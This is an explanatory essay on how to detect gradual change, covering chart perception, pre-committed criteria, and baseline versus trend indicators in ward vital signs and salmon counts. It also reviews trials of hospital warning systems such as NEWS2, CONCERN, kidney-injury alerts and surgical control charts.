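People who saw the lake chart rated the effect of climate change on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who saw the temperature chart (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports average ratings for the fictional town of 7.5 out of 10 in the lake group and 6.6 in the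 temperature group, and a similar gap when the researchers used records from real lakes.

Liu and colleagues think the lake chart creates an illusion of a sudden shift. Gradual warming produces a long run of frozen winters, then a mixed period, then mostly open water, and people tend to divide this into a "before" and an "after". In a follow-up, 73 per cent of people who saw the lake chart thought there was a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw such a point rated the impact higher.

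One objection is that the display exaggerates the change. Dubey told Grist that "We are not hoodwinking people", since both charts represent the same amount of warming. That answers the charge of selecting data, but people can still draw a false conclusion from accurate data. There was no sudden shift, and someone who believes there was may look for a cause in the wrong year. *Informing the Boiling Frog* also reports that the lake group rated the temperature change as larger than the temperature group did, even though only the temperature group had seen the temperatures. A rating out of 10 has no correct value, so the lake group may have overestimated the change or the temperature group may have underestimated it.

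For an alarm, I would worry less about exaggeration than about where the dividing line lies.

A yes-or-no chart shows change clearly only near its threshold, so a badly placed threshold can hide a large change until late. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below a fixed temperature, and winter averages are normally distributed. If the typical winter warms from three standard deviations below that temperature to one below, the share of winters in which the lake freezes falls from 99.9 to 84 per cent, which is easy to miss. If it warms by the same amount again, to one standard deviation above, the share falls from 84 to 16 per cent.

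The experiment also did not test whether a display prevents recalibration, because participants saw 80 years of data at once instead of living through the winters and getting used to them. It did not measure whether people acted differently, either.

### Choosing the criteria first

People can also commit to a criterion before they know which conclusion it will favour. In experiments published in 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for jobs such as police chief. For this stereotypically male job, people gave more weight to whichever qualifications the male applicant had. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

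Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated key parts of this work with a large sample and found no overall tendency to adjust the criteria to suit men. Male evaluators slightly favoured the female applicant, although 184 of the 194 scientists who made forecasts had expected men to discriminate against women. Attitudes may have changed in the intervening 15 years, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the study. The replication did not retest commitment, so it neither confirms nor refutes that part of the original finding.

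Better evidence comes from a large experiment by Charles Ebersole in 2019, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants read about studies that compared day care with care at home, using different methods and reaching different conclusions. People who saw the results straight away tended to reject the method whose results contradicted their existing beliefs. This bias disappeared among people who had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw the results. Parents, who had more at stake, were as biased as people who only intended to have children.

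This kind of commitment guards against rewriting a standard to suit a conclusion, which is what NASA did with its turbine blades. Ebersole's experiment did not test whether it also protects against gradual adaptation. His participants only had to choose between two named methods, which left little room for reinterpretation. A commitment to report anything "threatening" or "unethical" would leave much more, because the meaning of those words shifted in Levari's experiments.

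## Which comparison predicts trouble best: the last reading, the recent trend or a fixed baseline?

For slow changes, a fixed baseline seems to predict best, though the direct evidence comes mainly from studies of salmon. In hospitals, the recent trend adds a little to what the current reading shows, and the change since the last reading adds almost nothing. Researchers in both fields used old records to work out what each comparison would have shown at the time, then checked what happened next.

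### Vital signs on the ward

Nurses on an ordinary ward measure pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs every few hours. Most early warning scores use only the latest readings. Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016), in *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*, asked whether the earlier readings would help. They used records of 269,999 admissions to five hospitals in Illinois. In 16,452 of these, about 6 per cent, the patient died on the ward, had a cardiac arrest there or moved to intensive care.

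They built their models on 60 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. A model using only current vital signs had an AUC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78. Out of 100 pairs of patients in which one was about to deteriorate and the other was not, the model with trends would rank about four more correctly.

The gain depended on how they summarised the earlier readings. Adding the slope of a line through the previous six readings, which cover about a day, raised the AUC by 0.013 on average across the vital signs, and adding the lowest earlier value raised it by 0.012. Adding the change since the previous reading lowered it by 0.002. Extra information can make predictions worse because a model also fits chance patterns in the patients it was built on, and these don't recur in new patients.

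*The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019) reports results for single vital signs. For pulse, adding the slope raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.66, while adding the last change left it at 0.63. For oxygen saturation, adding either the slope or the last change lowered the AUC from 0.59 to 0.57, while adding the lowest earlier value raised it to 0.63. For breathing rate, the best single predictor, adding the highest earlier value raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73.

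A patient's highest or lowest earlier value shows how ill they have been, even if they later improve, so it differs from a trend. In *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions*, Forster, McKeever and colleagues tested this idea on lung patients in Nottingham using the National Early Warning Score. Most English hospitals use this score, which gives up to 20 points for vital signs outside a normal range. A score of 5 calls for an urgent review and 7 for an emergency one.

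Adding the highest score of the past 24 hours to the current score raised the AUC for death within a day from 0.888 to 0.902, and from 0.880 to 0.898 in a later group of patients. With a limit of 12 on the sum, the hospital would have had 9.2 per cent fewer alerts than with the usual limit of 5, and would have caught as many deaths. A patient who improves from 8 to 5 gets a sum of 13 and sets off the alarm, while one who stays at 5 gets 10 and does not. A trend alarm would rate the first patient as safer. Adding the change since the last score also helped a little in the first group, though it did not in the Illinois study.

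### How good is the hospital evidence?

Brekke and colleagues screened 7,366 references and found only two studies that met their criteria, the Illinois study and a study of 44,531 admissions in Ontario. The Ontario study compared patients' average scores in the first and last five days of their stay. Breathing scores rose in patients who died and fell in those who survived, but none of the trends was statistically significant. The method also relies on hindsight, since ward staff don't know in advance which five days will be the last of a patient's stay. Brekke and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the Illinois study and very low for the Ontario study.

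Later work mostly supports the same conclusion. In *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025) found three studies that added trend data to the current version of the score, including the one from Nottingham, and all three reported better predictions. But they did not assess the quality of the studies, and they warn that researchers with many variables can keep trying until something works and report only that.

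In *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022) followed 11,331 patients in three Finnish hospitals through their first three days on a ward. Among the 110 who died on days four to seven, the median score rose from 5 on the first day to 6 on the third. Among survivors it fell from 1.5 to 1. The groups were already 3.5 points apart on the first day, and the gap grew by only 1.5 points over the next two days. Some survivors had rising scores and some patients who died had falling ones, and Loisa and colleagues could not offer a threshold for use at the bedside. They did not test whether the trend predicted death better than the third day's score alone.

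Many patients have no recent rise in score to detect. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 264 such transfers in a Norwegian hospital. For the 169 patients with enough earlier readings, it compared the highest score in the last 24 hours with the highest in the 48 hours before that. The median change was zero, and 53 per cent of patients had the same score or a lower one, so an alarm based on a rise would have missed at least these patients. Only 16 per cent had newly crossed the threshold of 5.

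The level alarm did better, but still not well. A threshold of 5 would have flagged 62 per cent of the 264 transfers. It would also have flagged many other patients, since 18 per cent of all ward admissions in a later year reached 5 at least once. The transfers it missed more often involved internal bleeding or an abnormal heart rhythm.

The choice of outcome may make some of these alarms look more accurate than they are. About 80 per cent of the events in the Illinois study were moves to intensive care, which doctors decide on partly by looking at the vital signs. A trend may therefore predict the doctor's decision as well as the illness. Forster and colleagues used death instead, because the number of free beds and staff also affects who goes to intensive care. Treatment can have the opposite effect. If staff respond to a falling blood pressure and the patient recovers, a useful warning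 looks like a false alarm in the records.

### Why the last change is so noisy

Suppose each reading is the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one reading from another adds the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) to give 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The difference therefore contains the noise of both readings, but only the real change between them.

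The last change also adds less information than it seems to. It is the current reading minus the previous one, so adding it to a simple linear model that already includes the current reading is the same as adding the previous reading.

A slope uses more of the record. For n equally spaced readings, the standard deviation of the fitted slope is √(12 / (n(n² − 1))), which is 1.41 for two readings and 0.24 for six. The slope from six readings is about six times as precise because the noise partly averages out and the real change has more time to build up.

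The next table applies this to the steady drift used earlier, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations per period, after 30 readings.

| Comparison | Expected result | Noise (standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading minus the one before | 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| Slope over the last six readings | 0.1 per period | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mean of the last four readings minus mean of the first four | 2.6 | 0.71 | 3.7 |
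| Slope over all 30 readings | 0.1 per period | 0.021 | 4.7 |

At a ratio of 0.07, the last reading is higher than the one before only 53 per cent of the time, so the last change barely shows which way things are going. The six-reading slope has the right sign about 66 per cent of the time, and both long comparisons have the right sign more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

A sudden jump is easier to detect than a gradual drift. If the true value jumps by 5 standard deviations, the difference between the last two readings has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.5, which is enough to trigger a step alarm. Comparing the new reading with a well-measured normal level gives a ratio of 5, because the average of many old readings adds almost no noise. The step alarm is therefore most useful when nobody knows the normal level.

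### Eighteen salmon populations

Nearly all sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia return to spawn at age four and then die. In some populations, one year in every four has far more fish than the other three, so year-to-year changes in their numbers mostly reflect this cycle.

In *Reliability of Indicators of Decline in Abundance* (2012), Porszt, Peterman and colleagues tested 20 indicators of three kinds, using counts of spawning fish from 18 of these populations between 1938 and 2007. Some measured the fall from a historical baseline, such as the average of the first four-year generation on record. Others measured the fall from the highest numbers recorded. Two measured the rate of decline over the last three generations, or 12 years, a period the Red List of threatened species also uses.

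For each population and year, they calculated every indicator from the data up to that year. They then checked the rest of the record for a decline, which they defined in four ways, from a loss of 30 per cent to one of 90 per cent.

One of the best baseline indicators had a median AUC of 0.77. Of the two three-generation indicators, the one using smoothed counts had a median of 0.66 and the one using unsmoothed counts had 0.60. The smoothing was a four-year moving average, which evens out the cycle, and it tended to raise the AUC of the other indicators too.

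Indicators based on the highest numbers did worst, at 0.29 to 0.59. A value below 0.5 means that populations far below their peak tended to do better afterwards than those closer to it. Porszt and colleagues don't explain this, but possibly a population may be far below its peak because the peak was partly luck, or because the population has already fallen and is about to recover. They had fewer cases for these indicators, because some populations peaked too late in the record to leave enough years for the test.

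The ranking held up fairly well in tests using only the six populations with the best counts, or only the years before 1995, when fishing was heavier. Pooling populations caused more trouble. When ten populations were combined into one group, the baseline indicator never showed the group as declining, although it flagged single populations within it in eight years. Good years elsewhere can hide losses in one lake or stream when all the counts are added together.

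### Salmon in a computer

Eighteen populations from one river can't show how the indicators would fare with better or worse counts. d'Eon-Eggertson, Dulvy and Peterman, in *Reliable Identification of Declining Populations in an Uncertain World* (2015), therefore simulated salmon populations, whose true numbers they knew. The number of spawners, S, followed this rule from one generation to the next:

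S(t+4) = a × S(t) × exp(−b × S(t) + ε(t))

Here a is the population's productivity after losses to fishing, b is the effect of crowding and ε is the random variation between good and bad years. Without that variation, a population dwindles towards zero if a is below 1 and settles at a steady size if a is slightly above 1. The researchers drew a at random for each population, with an average of 1, so some populations declined and others didn't.

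The researchers simulated each population for 76 years. The first 12 years let it get going, the next 52 were the test period and the last 12 showed what happened afterwards. They added random errors to the true numbers to imitate imperfect counts, and repeated the process 500 times for each combination of chance variation and counting error.

The researchers used 20 indicators, similar to those in the earlier study, to class the population as declining or not in each year of the test period. They tried every threshold from a fall of 0 to 100 per cent. They checked each classification against the population's long-run trend, which they called a decline if numbers fell by more than 90 per cent between the end of the first period and the end of the last. They then calculated the AUC from the numbers of right and wrong classifications at every threshold.

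All 20 indicators had an AUC above 0.9 when there was very little counting error and very little variation between good and bad years. The researchers then raised the counting error until about a third of counts were wrong by more than a factor of two. Most indicators lost about 5 per cent of their AUC, but those based on the last three generations lost about 20 per cent. Large swings between good and bad years also hurt these indicators at least twice as much as most others.

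In one case with a fairly high counting error, the researchers allowed false alarms for 10 per cent of the populations that were not declining. At that false-alarm rate, the three-generation indicator missed about 40 per cent of the real declines, while a baseline indicator missed just under 5 per cent.

The problem was the short record, not the use of a rate. When d'Eon-Eggertson and colleagues fitted the rate of decline to all the available years and then expressed it as a loss per three generations, it was about as reliable as the best baseline indicators. If the errors are independent, a slope fitted to 52 yearly counts is about nine times as precise as one fitted to 12. Real errors often persist, as when poor conditions at sea last for several years, so averaging removes less of the noise. All the indicators did worse in simulations with strong persistence, but the three-generation ones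 were affected most.

### When a long baseline is too slow

The simulation favoured long-run indicators in two ways. The long-run trend used as the right answer included the same years as the indicators. By year 60, a baseline indicator covered about 70 per cent of the period that defined the answer, while a three-generation indicator covered less than 20 per cent. Each population also kept the same productivity throughout, so no healthy population began a lasting decline halfway through because fishing increased or a dam was built.

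The test on real salmon avoids the first problem because it compares each indicator only with what happened afterwards. The baseline still scored higher, 0.77 to 0.66. But these results come from one species in one river, and Porszt and colleagues don't know whether the ranking would hold for species with different life histories.

A fixed baseline can be slow to show a new decline. Suppose a stock grows from 100 to 200, stays there for ten years and then falls by 10 per cent a year. An alarm set at a 50 per cent fall from the original 100 fires in the fourteenth year of the decline, when the stock has lost more than three-quarters of its peak. An alarm set at an average fall of 5 per cent a year over 12 years fires in the sixth year, when the stock is still slightly above 100. A baseline alarm can also stay on long after a recovery begins. If a stock fell to 20 long ago and now grows by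 10 per cent a year, the same baseline alarm would stay on for another ten years.

A short trend misses the danger when a population has collapsed and then stays low, as d'Eon-Eggertson and colleagues point out. Shifting baseline syndrome hides this same situation. A fixed baseline can miss it too if the collapse came before the records began. For many sea fish, most of the data come from well after fishing started.

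In hospitals, even the current reading is compared with a fixed reference. A pulse of 130 is worrying because doctors know the normal range for adults, which helps to explain why current readings alone reached 0.74 in Illinois. Salmon have no such shared standard, since a number of spawners that is healthy for one lake may be disastrous for another, so each population needs its own record. The shared standard for people works less well for patients with long-term lung disease, whose normal readings differ from other people's. In the Nottingham data, a score of 5 caught 87 per cent of deaths among all lung patients but only 77 per cent among those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Loisa and colleagues cite a study of elderly patients in which departures from a person's own baseline warned of trouble more accurately than single measurements.

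A fixed baseline is the best choice for a slow change, if it suits the case and the early records are sound. A trend over several readings is better for detecting a recent change in direction, and the last change is useful mainly for sudden jumps where no baseline exists. Porszt and colleagues suggest testing indicators in combination, which could make up for some of these weaknesses but would add false alarms. If a baseline alarm and a trend alarm each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of healthy populations, counting an alarm from either would wrongly flag between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on how much their errors overlapped.

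## Do alarms save hospital patients?

Most randomised trials of hospital alarms have found no clear effect on deaths, even when the alarms predicted trouble well. A few large trials report a benefit from an alert for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a system that picks up nurses' growing concern, and control charts that surgical teams discussed at regular meetings. Alerts for kidney injury made no clear difference overall, but at two hospitals more patients died with the alerts than without.

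### How NEWS2 works

NEWS2, the current version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, is a level alarm. The Royal College of Physicians introduced the original score in 2012 and revised it in 2017. NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2 (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*).

Nurses measure the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use), systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers), pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it lies outside a normal range. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The ranges are the same for nearly all adults and don't change with a patient's recent readings.

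Suppose a patient is alert, has a normal temperature and is breathing ordinary air.

| Measurement | Reading | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12 to 20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Pulse | 95 | 51 to 90 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure | 105 | 111 to 219 | 1 |
| Temperature | 37.0°C | 36.1 to 38.0°C | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
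| Total | | | 5 |

A total of 5 requires an urgent review, although no single reading looks grave. To score 3, the breathing rate would have to reach 25 or the systolic pressure fall to 90. Some hospitals also use the score to set how often patients are checked. Scott and colleagues describe a Brazilian emergency department where nurses were to check patients who scored 0 every 12 hours and patients who scored 5 every hour.

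Like a cumulative alarm, NEWS2 adds up small departures, but across several vital signs at one moment instead of over time. So a patient who scores 4 at every check for three days never reaches the threshold of 5.

The fixed ranges also don't account for what is normal for each patient. Someone whose systolic pressure is always 105 gets a point at every check, while someone whose pressure has dropped from a usual 170 to 115 gets none. NEWS2 does have a separate oxygen scale for patients whose lungs can't clear enough carbon dioxide.

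Answering every alarm would take a lot of work. In the 200-bed Norwegian hospital that Torvik and colleagues studied, nurses recorded 12,212 scores of 5 or more in a year, or about 33 a day. If each one required an urgent review, staff would carry out more than 12,000 to catch fewer than 200 unplanned transfers to intensive care. On the ward for lung, cancer and blood diseases, 25 per cent of scores were 5 or higher, compared with 4 per cent on the ward for orthopaedic and ear, nose and throat surgery. Staff can raise the limits for patients whose scores always exceed them, but doing so moves the reference point.

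### Good prediction, uncertain benefit

*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarises 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. In emergency departments, the National Early Warning Score had an AUC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours, 0.86 for death within 48 hours, and 0.77 for death at any time during the hospital stay.

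The same overview found mixed evidence on whether using such scores reduces deaths, most of it from non-randomised studies. The randomised studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions and little or no effect on length of stay.

Scott and colleagues looked only at NEWS and NEWS2 and found 20 studies that compared using the score with not using it. Eleven had enough data on deaths to combine, which gave an odds ratio of 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). This means the odds of death, the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, were 21 per cent lower with the score.

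That result is weaker than it looks. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the score, and all of the apparent benefit came from these studies. This design cannot separate the score's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Many also compared different seasons, such as January to June with July to December. Eight of the 20 had appeared only as conference abstracts, and without those the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07), which is compatible with no effect.

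The largest study, which covered 13 million UK admissions, found no difference in deaths between hospitals that used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and those that didn't (odds ratio 1.00). However, the hospitals without NEWS used other warning scores, so the study compared one alarm with another and doesn't show that a hospital would do as well with no alarm. The only randomised trial, with nearly 70,000 patients in Belgium, also found no difference in deaths.

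Scott and colleagues think the problem may be how staff respond. They cite research that found staff often failed to follow the rules for calling help, and that fear, hierarchy and lack of confidence held them back. Deaths fell more in studies where hospitals introduced the score as part of a package, often with rules for calling a rapid response team, than in studies of the score alone. This supports their explanation only weakly, because they hadn't planned the comparison in advance and most of the studies had a before-and-after design. None of the 20 studies reported that the score harmed patients.

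### MERIT and later trials

In 2005, Ken Hillman and colleagues published the MERIT trial, an early randomised test of a hospital alarm. They randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 of which introduced a medical emergency team. Staff were to call the team when a vital sign crossed a fixed limit, such as a breathing rate above 36, a pulse above 140 or a systolic pressure below 90, or when they were seriously worried about a patient. The patient in the NEWS2 example would not have crossed any of these limits.

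Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, and the other hospitals made 3.1. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was similar, at 5.3 per 1,000 in hospitals with the teams and 5.9 in the others. Staff had called the team for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care.

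Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in the two groups combined during the study. A before-and-after comparison of the 12 hospitals might therefore have made a general improvement look like an effect of the teams.

Later trials have not settled the question. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 randomised trials, found in a search that ran until July 2026. Its main analysis of deaths used six of these to estimate the effect of three kinds of system.

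| System | Odds ratio for death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules or scores | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Alerts or displays based on a predictive model | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

A credible interval gives the range in which the true value probably lies. All three intervals include both a large benefit and serious harm, so the results are more inconclusive than negative. The trials that directly compared continuous monitoring with ordinary care had data on deaths for only 927 patients. Yin and colleagues calculate that 8,262 would be needed to detect a 20 per cent reduction in deaths.

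Researchers in some trials also had trouble keeping their groups comparable. CoMET tested a display of predicted risk. Staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display switched on, which could make a useful display look harmful.

The main estimates leave out two large trials with encouraging results. One included intensive care units as well as ordinary wards. The other, SCREEN, counted deaths in hospital over 90 days, which didn't fit the main analysis. SCREEN tested an electronic level alarm for possible sepsis in about 60,000 ward patients in Saudi Arabia. The alarm fired when at least two of three signs crossed fixed limits. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15 per cent lower with the alarm. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN to the other trials of rule-based alerts, the odds ratio was 0.86, but the interval still ran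 from 0.53 to 1.41, partly because their method allows for real differences between the systems.

### Nurses' concern as a signal

The large trial that included intensive care units tested CONCERN, a machine-learning system that can flag a patient before their vital signs become abnormal. Nurses often notice subtle changes in a patient, such as paleness or slight confusion, and may then take more measurements or write more notes than hospital policy requires. CONCERN searches the records for these signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, and uses them to estimate the patient's risk. It shows nurses and doctors a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and updates the icon every hour.

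Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the CONCERN early warning system in 74 units of four hospitals in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). They showed the system's icon in half the units, chosen at random, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They had earlier found that CONCERN could predict deterioration 42 hours sooner than other leading systems.

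In the group with the icon, 0.55 per cent of patients died, compared with 0.95 per cent in the group without it. NEJM Clinician puts this at one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care, the risk of death at any given moment was 36 per cent lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78).

The unadjusted percentages probably exaggerate the benefit. By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive care units ended up in the group without the icon, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die.

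A more serious problem is how the trial counted deaths. The analysis stopped at a patient's first recorded event, so a death that followed sepsis or an unexpected transfer to intensive care didn't count. Unexpected transfers were 25 per cent more likely with the icon, which may have taken some deaths out of the count.

This probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Unexpected transfers occurred in 1.53 per cent of stays with the icon and 1.35 per cent without it, a gap of 0.18 percentage points, while the gap in deaths was 0.40 points. Sepsis as a first event was also less common with the icon. But the icon may have changed which patients staff transferred as well as how many, so a count of all deaths would be more convincing.

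Rossetti and colleagues see the extra transfers as part of the benefit, because patients who reach intensive care earlier can get treatment earlier. Yin and colleagues agree that a rise in transfers isn't necessarily bad. They also report that the trial's ratio for length of stay was corrected from 0.91 to 0.96, so the reduction was less than half as large as first reported.

In CONCERN, the hospitals kept the same policies for calling help in both groups, and staff could ignore the icon. MERIT instead added a new response team but relied on nurses and doctors to notice extreme readings and call the team. If the CONCERN result holds up, an earlier signal can help even when the formal response stays the same.

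Britain has also tried to make more use of people's concerns. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* describes Martha's Rule, which followed the death of a 13-year-old girl from sepsis after hospital staff did not act on her family's worries. The rule lets anyone worried about a patient, including a family member, start an urgent clinical review.

### Alerts for kidney injury

Trials of kidney-injury alerts are the clearest randomised tests of an alarm based on a patient's own baseline. The alerts relied on creatinine, a waste product from muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Acute kidney injury is usually defined as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline within seven days. Low urine output can also meet the definition, but the alerts did not rely on it.

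This definition can catch a change that a level alarm would miss. A patient's creatinine can rise by half in a week, from 0.7 to 1.05, and still be within the normal range for many adults.

Like other moving baselines, one that covers only the past week can miss a slow change. Suppose creatinine starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.05 a day. The increase is only 0.1 in any 48 hours and no more than 35 per cent in any seven days, so the alert would never fire, even though creatinine would double in 20 days. Doctors classify such a slow loss of kidney function differently, and they might notice the high value anyway.

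A computer can apply the definition to every blood test, which makes it easy to randomise individual patients. In a trial published in 2015, Perry Wilson and colleagues randomised 2,393 patients at a Philadelphia hospital. For half of them, the system texted the doctor and the ward pharmacist when kidney injury began, without recommending any particular treatment. Within seven days, 5.9 per cent of the alert group and 5.1 per cent of the others had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alerts also made no clear difference to creatinine or the use of dialysis.

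Wilson's next trial, published in 2021, had 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. This time the alert appeared in the electronic record with a link to a set of suggested orders. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9 per cent of the others.

At the two hospitals that did not train doctors, 15.6 per cent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without alerts. The comparison included only 765 patients, and researchers who examine several subgroups will sometimes find a large difference by chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that extra alerts are harmless.

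Wilson and colleagues then tried alerts meant to prompt a specific action. In a 2023 trial of 5,060 patients taking drugs that can affect the kidneys, the alert named the drugs. Doctors stopped at least one of them within a day for 61 per cent of patients in the alert group and 56 per cent of the others. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1 per cent of the alert group and 25.3 per cent of the others, which might be a small benefit or chance.

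In a 2024 trial by Abinet Aklilu, Wilson and colleagues, a doctor and a pharmacist with expertise in kidney injury reviewed each of 4,003 patients soon after the alert and wrote recommendations. The treating doctors received these for only half the patients. Within a day, they had carried out 34 per cent of the recommendations they received and 24 per cent of those they never saw. The advice did not improve the combined outcome, which occurred in 19.8 per cent of patients whose doctors received it and 18.4 per cent of the others.

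Several things could explain these results. Creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail, doctors can see the blood tests without an alert, and most acute kidney injury has no specific treatment. The same doctors also treated patients in both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to everyone.

### Two trials of control charts

Two large trials used control charts to try to improve the results of surgery. One found fewer serious problems after operations, while the other found many more warning signs but no fewer infections.

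*Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports the SHEWHART trial, which covered 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery in 40 French hospital departments. The researchers randomly chose 20 departments to receive control charts, and the other 20 carried on as usual. They compared results from 2014 and 2015 with those from 2017 and 2018.

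Each chart showed a department's quarterly rate of deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations or severe complications. The centre line was the hospital's own average. A signal occurred when a single point lay more than three standard deviations from that line, or when two of three successive points lay more than two standard deviations from it.

In each department with charts, a surgeon and a colleague led the work and attended training days. They put the charts on the operating-room wall, held team meetings, kept a log of changes in care and drew up an improvement plan. Over the two years, the average department held seven meetings of nearly an hour, with about nine people at each, and logged 20 changes.

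In the departments with charts, the share of patients who had a major adverse event rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.1 per cent. In the others, it rose from 11.0 to 12.0 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds fell by 5 per cent with charts and rose by 7 per cent without them. The trial's main result, 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 0.96), is the ratio of these two odds ratios, 0.95 and 1.07. The benefit therefore came largely from avoiding the deterioration that occurred in the departments without charts. Duclos and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 93 deaths, with a confidence interval of 2 to 183.

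The median hospital had only three signals on its charts in two years, and some of those were signals of improvement. Yet an estimated 362 major adverse events were prevented, or about 18 per hospital. So few signals seem unlikely to have prevented so many events. The regular meetings may have mattered more, and Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that attention to quality, rather than the charts, could explain the improvement.

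The nine departments that followed the programme most closely had a better result than the other eleven (0.84 compared with 0.93). But nobody randomised how closely they followed it, and well-run departments might have improved anyway. The hospitals were also volunteers, the first 40 to respond of the 134 the researchers contacted.

Early 2RIS tested charts for surgical site infections, which develop where the surgeon operated. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's design. The trial covered 13 kinds of operation at 29 community hospitals in the south-eastern United States. The researchers divided these into 105 groups, each of related operations at one hospital. All groups began with the usual surveillance, and every three months the researchers added the charts for a few more groups, in random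 order.

A computer checked two charts every week. One compared the hospital's infection rate over 12 months with the rate at the other hospitals in its network. The other compared the hospital's recent rate with its own rate in an earlier three-month period. Both baselines moved forward with time. The researchers set the alarm limit at only one standard deviation because they wanted to catch as many real increases as possible and have experts weed out the false alarms.

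The charts were good at detecting problems. Baker, Ilieş and colleagues reported at a conference that, in a test on old data, the method detected all 30 outbreaks, 29 of them earlier than the usual surveillance had. During the trial, the charts led to 74 formal investigations and the usual surveillance led to 24, according to the trial's final report. A 2021 conference abstract had given 104 and 25.

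Infections followed 0.87 per cent of operations with the charts and 0.79 per cent without them. The adjusted ratio was 1.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30), so the difference could be due to chance.

### Did the response make the difference?

| | SHEWHART | Early 2RIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the signal first | The surgical team | Infection specialists outside the hospital |
| What surgeons had to do | Review charts at team meetings and plan improvements | Consider recommendations after an investigation |
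| What happened | 19 of 20 departments introduced an improvement plan | Hospitals followed all the advice after 22% of investigations |
| Comparison group | Usual care, with no added programme | Infection surveillance with reports every six months |
| Main outcome | Major adverse events, about 11% of patients | Surgical site infections, under 1% of operations |
| Result | Ratio of odds ratios 0.89 | Rate ratio 1.10 |

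In the American trial, a signal went first to specialists at Duke University, who reviewed it without knowing which hospital it came from. If they thought it needed action, they spoke to the hospital's infection staff, collected details of the cases and sent recommendations to the surgical staff. Hospitals followed all of the advice after 21 of the 97 investigations that led to written recommendations, and some of it after 73. Baker and colleagues blame the incomplete follow-through on weak support from key surgical staff.

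Of the infections that the team investigated, 99 per cent followed operations in which staff had missed at least one of ten recommended practices. Staff had used a prevention checklist in only 30 per cent of these cases. However, the team didn't examine patients without infections in the same way, so these lapses may have been routine and not the cause of the increases.

The difference in response fits the results but doesn't establish the cause, because neither trial randomised who received the signal or what they had to do about it. The trials also measured different outcomes. SHEWHART counted surgical site infections among severe complications, along with sepsis, cardiac arrest and blood clots in the lungs. These complications did not clearly fall (0.96, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). SHEWHART therefore had no clear effect on the outcome closest to the one in Early 2RIS,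 even though surgeons received the charts directly.

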